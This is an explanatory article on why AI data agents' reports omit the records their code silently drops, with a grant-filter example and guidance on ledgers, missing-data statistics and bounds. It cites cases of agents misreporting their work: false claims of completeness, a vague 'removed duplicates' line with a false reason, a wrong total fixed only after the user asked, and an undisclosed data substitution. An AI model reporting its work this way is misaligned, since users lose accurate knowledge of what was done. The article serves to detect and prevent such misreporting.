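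### Why automatic checkers ignore omissions

A tool that compares a description with the code and lists every omission is possible in principle but impractical without further limits, as Xu, Wahab and colleagues (2026) explain in *DocPrism*. They collected 1,991 documented functions from 20 popular projects and asked models to find inconsistencies between each function and its documentation. Llama 3.1 flagged 90% to 97% of the functions, depending on the dataset, and GPT-4.1 flagged 82% to 91%.

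Many of the flags concerned details the documentation did not mention. For example, one function moved to the start of a list before reading an item from it. A programmer who uses the function doesn't need to know this, and hardly anyone would keep using a tool that reports such details for nine out of ten functions.

DocPrism therefore has the model sort its findings into three groups: documented behaviour that the code lacks, contradictions, and code that the documentation doesn't mention. The tool then deletes the third group. This reduced the share of flagged functions to between 14% and 19%, and the researchers manually confirmed errors in 11% of all the functions. Deleting the third group is sensible for their purpose, but if a function's documentation read "Selects adults with income below 30,000", its line `except Exception: continue` would fall into that group.

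The omission would be easier to catch if the summary said "Returns every adult in the file with income below 30,000." This wording claims completeness, which is false for the grant filter if even one eligible applicant typed their income with a comma. A reviewer can ask the agent whether it would make that claim. The agent may wrongly say yes, since false claims of completeness were the most common type that Yang and colleagues found, at 110 of 339. But the reviewer can disprove the claim by finding a single eligible applicant outside the 450.

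The reviewer can also ask for only the undocumented lines that affect which records remain, which are part of the group that DocPrism deletes. The grant filter has only a few such lines.

### Summaries are meant to state the purpose

One explanation for the omissions is that good code summaries normally leave out error handling. In *Icing on the Cake*, Sridhara, Roychowdhury and colleagues (2024) tested ways to generate short descriptions of Java functions at the telecom company Ericsson. In one of their four prompts, they told the model to ignore exception handling, logging, and cleanup such as closing files. They call this code "absolutely imperative" for the program but regard it as clutter that can hide the program's purpose.

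The prompt that scored best overall only limited the summary to 20 words and did not mention exceptions. The scores measured similarity to comments by Ericsson's developers, so mentioning a handler that the developer had left out of the comment did little to raise a model's score.

In one example from Sridhara and colleagues, a model's short summary of a function that validates geometric shapes listed the checks on latitude, longitude and altitude but omitted what happens when a check fails. The developer's comment had mentioned that the function raises an exception if a shape is invalid. Sridhara and colleagues present the model's summary as more informative than the developer's comment.

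Industrial reviewers have asked for less detail too. In *Precision in Practice*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed machine-written summaries to four documentation experts who work on Huawei's HarmonyOS operating system. The experts rejected 57.4% of them, mostly for reasons other than factual errors. One common reason was too much detail about how a function works.

In one rejected summary, GPT-4.5 wrote that a function passes an event on only if it matches the expected action. The experts considered this filter condition noise. The official version states that the system calls the function when an event arrives and that developers can add their own business logic there, but it omits the condition.

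Detail can also disappear when a model summarizes other summaries. *Hierarchical Repository-Level Code Summarization for Business Applications Using Local LLMs* (Dhulshette, Shah and Kulkarni, 2025) presents a method that first describes each function under headings such as inputs, outputs, workflow and side effects. It then combines these into a description of each file, and uses only each file's purpose and role to describe the whole package. The description of a function's workflow might mention that it skips records, but the package description probably would not.

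This explanation fits the grant report well, since the agent stated the purpose and left out the handler. But these studies concern documentation for programmers who want to use a function, and none examined an agent's final report to the person who requested the data. It is plausible, though untested, that agents picked up the convention from code comments and applied it to reports, where it suits the reader less well.

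### Some of the behaviour has no words in the code

The agent's summary may also leave out behaviour that comes from library defaults, such as the matching of blank emails, because no text in the agent's code describes it.

This can explain only part of the omission in the grant filter. Visible instructions cause 65 of the 215 silent exclusions. `continue` drops 40 applicants, and `or 0` gives another 25 an age that fails the test. The other 150 depend partly on a library default, but the code also contains `errors="coerce"`, which should lead anyone who knows pandas to expect missing incomes.

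An execution contract has the same gap. The sample contract in *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents*, for a question about average revenue per active customer excluding trial accounts, includes the filter `customers.account_type != 'trial'`. In SQL, this condition also drops every customer whose account type is NULL. The query would match the contract exactly, but neither would contain an explicit rule for those customers.

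The sample contract also joins customers to their revenue without specifying the type of join. An inner join would drop active customers who bought nothing in the quarter, making the average too high.

The agent's program also never counted the incomes that failed to convert, so the agent could not have reported that there were 120 without running more code.

### Models describe what such code usually does

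Khatib and colleagues offer a third explanation for the incorrect summaries. When GPT-4 recognized a familiar algorithm, it often described the standard version instead of the altered one. Names and labels also led to errors. One function originally printed each customer's wallet balance. The altered copy printed the contents of the shopping cart but kept the label "Wallet:", and GPT-4 still described it as printing wallet balances.

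In the Ericsson study, Sridhara and colleagues also found that summaries became less similar to the developers' comments when they replaced each function's name with "MASKED". If an agent calls its filter `select_eligible`, a summary that relies on the name will describe it as selecting eligible applicants, whatever the code does.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found a related pattern in whole sessions when they compared each agent's report with its stated plan and its recorded actions. The report resembled the actions more closely when the agent had followed its plan, and resembled the plan more the further the agent had departed from it. The comparison is coarse, because it sorts all work into six types of action such as reading and writing. Still, a report that resembles the plan more than the actions is more likely to repeat the officer's request than to describe what happened to the records.

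This explanation is somewhat weaker now that models have improved. When GPT-5.2 noticed a planted change, it called the change a mistake nearly half the time, using words such as "bug" or "incorrect". But it was reacting to departures from the usual pattern, and a loop that skips bad rows with `except Exception: continue` is common, so a model that is good at spotting odd code has no particular reason to mention it.

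### Nobody asked

The fourth explanation is that models can often describe these effects but only do so when the request calls for it. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) gave models short Python functions with inputs and asked what each function would return. In 834 cases, the correct answer was that the function would raise an exception. The original prompt did not mention exceptions, while a second version added one sentence about them and one example.

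| Model | Correct exception, original prompt | Correct exception, prompt mentions exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 14.8% | 80.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 48.6% | 98.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 72.0% | 88.5% |

GPT-5.2 could evidently work out most of these exceptions, since the functions and inputs were the same both times. Part of the gain probably comes from the answer format. The original prompt limited the model to filling in a value, which left no obvious place for an exception, and the new example showed where to put one. A request for a short report on a filter has the same problem if it provides no place to list exclusions.

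Spiess and colleagues found that a prompt mentioning both exceptions and data types lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy from 81% to 76% on inputs that cause no error, partly because the model predicted exceptions that did not occur. An agent that has to list possible exclusions may likewise name some that affect no record in the file. Counting the records each exclusion affects identifies these, because their count is 0.

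In Vagabond Research's *The Bug That Shipped*, five models wrote code for ten common tasks and then reviewed it, across 3,000 trials. They found the planned fault 13% of the time when given an open request for a review, and every time when asked about it directly. In one case, a model praised its code for reading a table row by row, although the code loaded the whole table into memory.

This evidence is weaker because it comes from a personal newsletter and the direct questions contained much of the answer. For example, "What happens if 1,000 clients hit this simultaneously?" already includes the situation that causes the fault. Most of the faults also concerned how a program behaves in a large live system. The models were better at finding faults visible in the code itself, and one review of a task scheduler did list silent exceptions.

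Yang and colleagues provide a fairer comparison with a current model, GPT-6 Astra. They gave it agents' reports and the records of the work. When they asked it only to find any unfaithful claims, it found 60%. When they had it check each claim against the types of error they had identified, without revealing which claims were false, it found 87% and raised fewer false alarms. These checks cover only false claims, so they don't show how well the model would find omissions.

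Of the four explanations, this one has the best experimental support. It is also the easiest to act on, because the reviewer only has to change the request:

> List every line that can remove a record, combine two records, or change a value that a later condition uses. For each line, run the code and give the number of records affected. Include lines that affect none.

This is more useful than asking a second model whether the filter looks right, because a model reviewer in Parris's trial approved code that the scanner had flagged for hidden failures.

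Researchers could test this explanation directly by giving agents the same filtering task with and without a request to report exclusions, then counting how many of the known losses appear in each report.

### The case for short summaries

Including all this could make a summary too long to be useful. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich point out that a report covering every action would be as long as the log. The officer wants to know who qualifies for a grant, and could easily miss the 120 unreadable incomes in three pages about imports, data types and file handling.

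The objection is right about descriptions of code, and the HarmonyOS experts were right to reject details that their readers did not need. But the officer needs to know that the filter dropped 70 people for typing a comma, because that is information about the applicants and determines who receives money.

An account of exclusions can also stay short, because it needs only one line for each reason, regardless of the number of records or the length of the program. The grant filter needs five lines, including the one for people who really fail the rule. If a filter has 30 reasons, the summary can give the reasons that exclude the most records and a total for the rest, with the full list in a file.

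Other areas of work with AI agents already do this. *Code Isn't Memory* (2026), which compares coding agents, left out 26 test runs and publishes a file with one row per run, giving the reason for leaving it out and the evidence. The paper itself has only a small table that lists five reasons and counts the runs under each for every version of the agents. Even this table shows that all five runs with cut-off responses came from the same agent, which a single total would not have shown.

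### Write the exclusion part from the ledger

The agent should not write the account of exclusions from memory, because the program can print it from the ledger:

```python
counts = ledger.value_counts()
assert counts["kept"] == len(result)

print(f"Kept {counts['kept']} of {len(source):,} applications")
for reason, n in counts.drop("kept").items():
    print(f"Left out {n}: {reason}")
```

For the grant file, this prints:

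```
Kept 450 of 1,000 applications
Left out 335: fails the stated rule
Left out 120: income unreadable
Left out 40: date unreadable
Left out 30: email matched another
Left out 25: age blank
```

The second line of the code stops the program if the result contains an applicant twice, as it would after a join with repeated postcodes. Any unexplained losses also appear in the printed list.

*Rollout Cards* (2026), which proposes a standard for publishing the records of agent experiments, follows the same principle. Each published score comes with a "drops manifest", a record of which rows and fields the analysis read and which exclusions it applied. The software logs what the analysis reads, so part of the manifest is recorded automatically. People still have to describe losses that don't appear in the log.

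The agent can then turn the printed lines into a summary for the officer:

> Of the 1,000 applications, 450 are from adults with income below 30,000, and 335 are from people who are under 18 or have an income of 30,000 or more. The filter left out the other 215 for other reasons, and some of these applicants may be eligible. In 120 of them, the code could not read the income, which contains a comma in 70 cases, such as "28,500", and is blank in 50. Another 40 have a submission date in a different format. Another 30 have no email address, so the code treated them as repeats of another application without one. The remaining 25 have no age, which the code counted as 0. The code did not fill in a missing age or income for any of the 450. The 215 original applications are in `left_out.csv`.

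The split of the 120 incomes into 70 and 50 comes from the count of failed conversions. The sentence about filled-in values is included because the ledger lists reasons only for dropped records, so it would not show applicants kept by a default value.

The code and its 450 applicants are the same as before, but every exclusion is now stated. The reasons for the exclusions may still be poor, but the officer can now ask the agent to accept commas and the other date format, restore the 30 applicants without an email address, and contact the 75 who left their income or age blank.

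The wording has to be specific. Agents could describe the same steps in phrases that sound like disclosure but would not help the officer:

| Vague phrase | What the officer would not learn |
|---|---|
| "Removed 30 duplicates" | The 30 are different people who left the email field blank |
| "Converted income to a numeric column" | 120 incomes became missing, and 70 of them were readable |
| "Handled missing ages" | The code counted 25 unknown ages as 0, which fails the rule |
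| "Skipped invalid rows" | The 40 rows are valid applications with dates in another format |

"Removed 30 duplicates" is the worst of these because it gives the correct count but a false reason. An officer who reads it has no reason to check further. Sampling five of those rows would reveal the error, because each would have a blank email but a different age and income.

The agent should copy the numbers from the program's output instead of retyping them. In one case from Yang and colleagues, an agent added four items to a list of six and reported a total of 14 instead of 10. It also wrote the wrong total in a project file, and corrected the report and the file only after the user questioned the increase.

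The agent should also produce this part last. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) followed agents analysing data from a well-known study of the minimum wage. About 23.5% of them edited their final analysis script after they started writing the report. A count in the text can go out of date this way, though the edits don't prove that any report was wrong. If the officer asks for commas to be accepted and the agent changes only the code, the summary will still list 70 applicants who are no longer missing for that reason. Reprinting the ledger after every change to the filter prevents this.

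## Decide whether the lost records change the result

If the officer pays only the 450 applicants who remain, every eligible person among the 215 whom the filter silently dropped loses a grant. An average calculated from the 450 can still be sound if the missing people resemble them.

### Why the values are missing

Statisticians classify missing values by what determines the chance that a value is missing. *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*, part of a textbook on missing data, traces this classification to a 1976 paper by Rubin.

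| Standard name | The chance that a value is missing | Example in the grant file |
|---|---|---|
| Missing completely at random | Is the same for every record | A software fault blanks 50 incomes, whoever the applicants are |
| Missing at random | Depends only on recorded information | Paper applicants skip the income box more often, but those who skip it earn as much as other paper applicants |
| Missing not at random | Depends on the missing value itself, even among people who are otherwise alike on record | People with no income leave the box blank |

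If values are missing completely at random, dropping the incomplete records only makes the results less precise. Despite the name, values are "missing at random" when a recorded field explains the pattern of missing values. Dropping the incomplete records can then skew a total or an average, but an analyst can use that field to correct it. If values are missing not at random, an analyst can't correct the result from the file alone.

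The observed data can rule out "missing completely at random" but can't distinguish "missing at random" from "missing not at random" (Hughes, Heron and colleagues, 2019, *Accounting for missing data in statistical analyses*). Someone who knows the applicants has to judge why they might leave their income blank.

Losses caused by code are often easier to resolve than those caused by missing data. In 140 of the 215 lost applications, the file contains both the age and the income, so repairing the code shows which of those applicants qualify. Only the other 75, which lack an age, an income or both, have missing data in the statistical sense.

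Whether code drops a record can also depend on the value itself. If the conversion to a number fails on commas, the filter drops only people with incomes of 1,000 or more, because smaller incomes have no comma.

### Compare loss rates between groups

Suppose 200 of the applications came on paper and 800 online, and the file records which.

| Form of application | Applications | Silent exclusions | Loss rate |
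|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | 200 | 100 | 50.0% |
| Online | 800 | 115 | 14.4% |
| Total | 1,000 | 215 | 21.5% |

The filter's code doesn't check whether someone applied online or on paper. But a website can require an email address and one date format, while paper applicants write the date as they like and may have no email. If the form of application made no difference, about 43 of the 215 lost records would be paper applications, and chance would rarely produce more than 55. The actual number is higher, so the losses are not completely at random.

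The ledger already contains what the reviewer needs for this comparison:

```python
lost = ~ledger.isin(["kept", "fails the stated rule"])
lost.groupby(source["form"], dropna=False).agg(["sum", "count", "mean"])
```

The comparison is worth repeating for region, language and any other recorded field that matters to the programme. Results for small groups need some caution because, at an overall loss rate of 21.5%, a group of eight has about a 7% chance of losing at least half its records even if the filter treats everyone alike.

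Unequal losses can reverse a comparison between groups. The filter applied the officer's rule to usable values for 785 applicants, and 450 passed while 335 failed. Suppose these applicants included 100 who applied on paper, of whom 80 passed, and 685 who applied online, of whom 370 passed.

| | Paper | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Selected, as a share of all applications | 40% (80 of 200) | 46% (370 of 800) |
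| Selected, as a share of those with usable values | 80% (80 of 100) | 54% (370 of 685) |

Among the people whose eligibility the code tested, paper applicants qualify much more often than other applicants, but dividing the number selected by all applications makes them appear to qualify slightly less often.

The same figures can be used to correct for the lost records. Scaling up the overall pass rate gives 450 ÷ 785 × 1,000, or about 573 eligible people, but this gives paper applicants too little weight because they are 20% of the file and only 13% of the 785 tested. Counting each tested paper applicant as 2 people (200 ÷ 100) and each tested online applicant as 1.17 (800 ÷ 685) gives 160 + 432 = 592 eligible people. Hughes and colleagues describe this method, called inverse probability weighting. The estimate is right only if, within each group, the lost applicants resemble the tested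 ones.

### The same deletion can be harmless for one question and harmful for another

Suppose a researcher later surveys the applicants about their savings and estimates how savings rise with income. If the poorest applicants tend to leave their income blank, dropping records with blank incomes makes the average income too high. But dropping them need not distort the relation between income and savings, as long as people with the same income save the same amount whether or not they reported their income.

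Hughes and colleagues give a general version of this rule. Regression models estimate how an outcome changes with other variables. In most of them, dropping incomplete records causes no bias if the chance that a record is complete does not depend on the outcome once the model accounts for those variables. This can hold even when values are missing not at random. In the following table, the outcome would be savings and the explanatory variable would be income. Linear regression predicts a number, and logistic regression predicts a yes or no.

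| The chance that a value is missing depends on | Linear regression | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in the data | Unbiased | Unbiased |
| The explanatory variable | Unbiased | Unbiased |
| The outcome only | Usually biased | Unbiased |
| Both | Usually biased | Usually biased |

Filling in missing values is not always safer than dropping the records. Most multiple imputation software, which fills each gap with several plausible values, assumes that values are missing at random. If the poorest people leave their income blank, that assumption fails, and the imputed incomes can bias a regression that would have been sound without those records.

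Deleting records can also change a number that the code calculates later. *DSGym* (Nie, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system for testing data agents, describes a task with a table of passengers. The agent had to delete every row without a cabin and replace missing ages with the median age. Qwen3-Coder-480B calculated the median before the deletion and reported 28. The expected answer, with the median calculated after the deletion, was 36. Both orders leave 204 rows, so a row count would not reveal the difference.

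Nie and colleagues classify this as a failure to follow instructions, but the task asked for "the median age of all passengers", which a person could easily take to mean everyone in the original table. Passengers with a recorded cabin were evidently older than the rest, so the deletion affects any result that depends on age, whichever reading is right.

### Bound the result instead of guessing

The officer can also calculate how far the lost records could move the result. Assuming the 450 kept applicants are correct, the true number of eligible people is between 450 (if none of the 215 lost applicants qualifies) and 665 (if all of them do).

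Economists call these worst-case bounds, and *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) describes them as free of assumptions about the missing data. The range is 45% to 66.5% of all applications, and its width of 21.5 points equals the share of records lost. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) derives this equality for any proportion with missing outcomes. Collecting ten times as many applications would not narrow the range if the filter still lost 21.5% of them.

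Recovering values narrows the range. Suppose the agent reads the 70 incomes with commas correctly, and 42 of those applicants are eligible. The minimum rises to 450 + 42 = 492. With 145 applicants still undecided, the maximum is 492 + 145 = 637. Accepting the other date format and the blank emails would settle another 70 cases, leaving only the 75 applicants with blank ages or incomes undecided. The range would then be 75, however many of those 70 qualify.

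It is useful to record why each record was lost. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016), which studies HIV prevalence in Malawi, shows that knowing why test results are missing can give narrower bounds on prevalence than knowing only that they are missing.

Whether a range is narrow enough depends on the decision. If the programme can pay for 700 grants, it has enough money even in the worst case. If it can pay for 650, the original range is too wide to tell, but reading the numbers that contain commas lowers the maximum to 637, so the money is enough. If it can pay for only 500, the officer has to find out more.

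Each group's range is as wide as its loss rate. In the split above, between 40% and 90% of paper applicants are eligible, and between 46% and 61% of online applicants. These ranges overlap, so without further assumptions the officer can't say which group qualifies more often.

The usual complaint about this method is that it gives such wide ranges. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician Cochran tried worst-case bounds on surveys in 1953 and abandoned them because they were often too conservative. They also fail for an average when incomes have no upper limit, because a single missing income could be any amount, however large. They still work for a median, which the officer can calculate once with every missing income set very low and once with every one set very high.

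The estimate of 592 is more convenient than a range, but it depends on an assumption that can't be confirmed from the file. For the grant file, it makes sense to repair the code first, then report both the estimate and the range. The minimum of 450 also holds only if every kept record should have been kept. If a default had let in people of unknown income, they would have to count as undecided too.

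### What studies of fairness have found

*Fair Preprocessing* (2021) separately analysed each stage of programs that drop incomplete records before training a machine-learning model. It found that filtering data and removing rows with missing values changed the makeup of the data and introduced bias into the predictions. In two of the programs, the cause was a call to `df.dropna()`, which deletes every row with a missing value. Three popular tools for measuring fairness also removed incomplete rows or columns, so they could not show the effect of the deletion.

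In *Fairness and Missing Values*, Martínez-Plumed, Ferri and colleagues (2019) found that rows with missing values were usually fairer than the rest, so deleting them removes some of the fairest data. One reason they give for why such rows are unusual is that people in disadvantaged groups may be more reluctant to give information that others could use against them.

Bhatti, Sandrock and Nienkemper-Swanepoel (2025), in *The influence of missing data mechanisms and simple missing data handling techniques*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They took three complete datasets on credit risk, income and repeat offending, and set the rate of missing data to 50%. They did this in three ways, one for each type of missingness. They then deleted the incomplete rows or filled the gaps by one of three simple methods, trained four kinds of model, and measured the gaps between groups in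 three ways:

- the share of everyone whom the model accepts
- the share accepted among people whose true outcome is favourable
- the share accepted among people whose true outcome is unfavourable

On average, deleting the rows gave the smallest gaps, and filling in the missing values with the most common value or with values from similar records gave the largest. After allowing for interactions, Bhatti and colleagues found no significant effect of the type of missingness.

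That result offers little reassurance about the grant filter, because the experiment deleted records only from the training data. The models were tested on complete records, so everyone in the test set received a decision, whereas the grant filter drops applicants before they receive one. A small gap also doesn't mean the decisions are right, since a model that rejects everyone has no gap.

The results for types of missingness also vary more than the summary suggests. For men and women in the income data, the type had a significant effect on two of the three measures, but that effect depended on how the missing values were handled. Bhatti and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Zhang and Long that found a link between fairness and the type of missingness.

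Checking each group separately is useful even when the total looks right. *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026) used language models to fill in missing answers about preparing for disasters. In one test, a method had almost no overall error only because its errors for vulnerable people cancelled out its errors for everyone else.

### Tools that trace the shift

*Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) reported that its survey found no tool to help practitioners map how their preprocessing choices affect bias. The mlinspect library does part of this job. According to *Instrumentation and Analysis of Native ML Pipelines via Logical Query Plans* (2024), it extracts the sequence of operations from Python code that uses popular libraries, then adds code that can record how each operation changes the proportions of sensitive groups. It can also track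 which input rows each later row came from.

Proportions alone can understate a loss. In the grant example, paper applications make up 20% of the input and 18% of the selected applications (80 of 450). A reviewer who saw this two-point drop would be unlikely to suspect that the filter had silently lost half of all paper applications. The share stays high because so many of the remaining paper applicants qualify. Tracking individual rows avoids this problem because the reviewer can count the losses in each group.

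### The COVID-19 cases that England lost in 2020

A spreadsheet limit caused one of the best-documented losses of this kind. Public Health England, which was then responsible for collecting test results in England, reported in its *PHE statement on delayed reporting of COVID-19 cases* (2020) that the daily totals for 25 September to 2 October left out 15,841 positive tests.

BBC News' *Excel* attributes the loss to an old file format, chosen by the agency's developers, that holds only about 65,000 rows. Laboratories sent their results as text files, and an automatic process copied them into Excel templates in that format. Each test took up several rows, so a template had room for about 1,400 cases, and the process left off the rest even though nobody had written a rule to exclude them.

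The agency had initially reported 50,786 cases for those eight days, so the missing cases were almost a quarter of the corrected total. *Does Contact Tracing Work?* (Fetzer and Graeber, 2020) puts them at 15 to 20% of all cases, apparently using a different total. Most of the missing cases were from the latest days. A row limit removes more records when there are more to store, so it understates an epidemic most when cases are rising.

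How much the loss mattered depends on the result. The daily totals were wrong. In *Coronavirus update on testing and treatments*, Hancock, then health secretary, told Parliament that the corrected data had not substantially changed the official assessment of the epidemic or the basis for decisions on local restrictions. Patients had received their results on time, but the missing records had not reached the contact tracers, who warn people that they have been near an infected person.

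Researchers disagree about the harm from that delay. Fetzer and Graeber compared areas of England and estimated more than 125,000 additional infections and 1,500 additional deaths. Findlater, Pierotti and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the impact on health outcomes of an event*, followed the affected people individually and compared 15,285 delayed cases with 43,742 cases from the same period that the fault had not affected.

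| | Delayed | Not delayed |
|---|---|---|
| Typical time from test to completed tracing | 6 days | 3 days |
| Cases with completed tracing | 80% | 83% |
| Infections among secondary contacts outside the household | 7.9% | 5.9% |
| Hospital admissions among secondary contacts | 3.4% | 3.2% |

Secondary contacts are people exposed to someone the original case infected. The delay was associated with more infections among those outside the household, but Findlater and colleagues found no clear difference in hospital admissions or deaths. They think the earlier method may have overestimated the harm, partly because it used a different range of dates to identify the affected cases.

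The study that followed the affected people covers only contacts whom people reported, and deaths were too rare to reveal a small difference. Several of the researchers also worked for the agency that took over Public Health England's role. Even so, the study gives more direct evidence than a comparison of regions, so the true harm was probably well below the earlier estimate.

This comparison was possible because the agency could list the missing records. Findlater and colleagues also knew that all of these records came from community testing, not hospitals, so they chose a comparison group from community testing too. The grants officer can make the same kind of comparison with the 215 applications in `left_out.csv`.

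### Judge the exclusion by its effect

A reviewer who finds a silent exclusion cannot tell from the code alone whether anyone intended it. The line `except Exception: continue` looks the same whether the agent wrote it out of habit or decided that malformed applications should not count.

Analyses written by people often leave the same doubt. *How are missing data in covariates handled in observational time-to-event studies* reviewed 148 cancer studies, 86% of which did not state their assumptions about the missing data. Researchers analysed only complete records in 35 studies, and in another 31 they seemed to do the same without clearly saying so. Such analyses discarded 32% of patients on average, more than the grant filter's 21.5%.

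A deliberate choice can change a result as much as an accident can. In another task from Nie and colleagues, an agent had to compare cells from blood and lung, but the data contained no cells labelled as blood. The agent used lymph node cells instead without saying so, and got 0.1761 for the difference between the two groups. Human experts used spleen cells and got 0.0668. The question mentioned neither substitute.

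The reviewer can describe the filter's effect without deciding whether it was intended. This filter leaves out half of the paper applications and a seventh of the online ones. The officer would probably not find that reasonable, but may accept the same filter if it is described only as leaving out applications with the date in another format.

The officer should decide how to treat the remaining unknowns before seeing which choice gives the more convenient result. Hughes and colleagues give researchers the same advice, and *Framework for the treatment and reporting of missing data in observational studies* also recommends planning the treatment of missing data in advance, then reporting the results of every analysis, including any that test a different assumption. For the grant file, the officer could decide to contact the 75 people with blank fields and set a deadline for replies, then report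 the number of eligible applicants with and without those who never answer.
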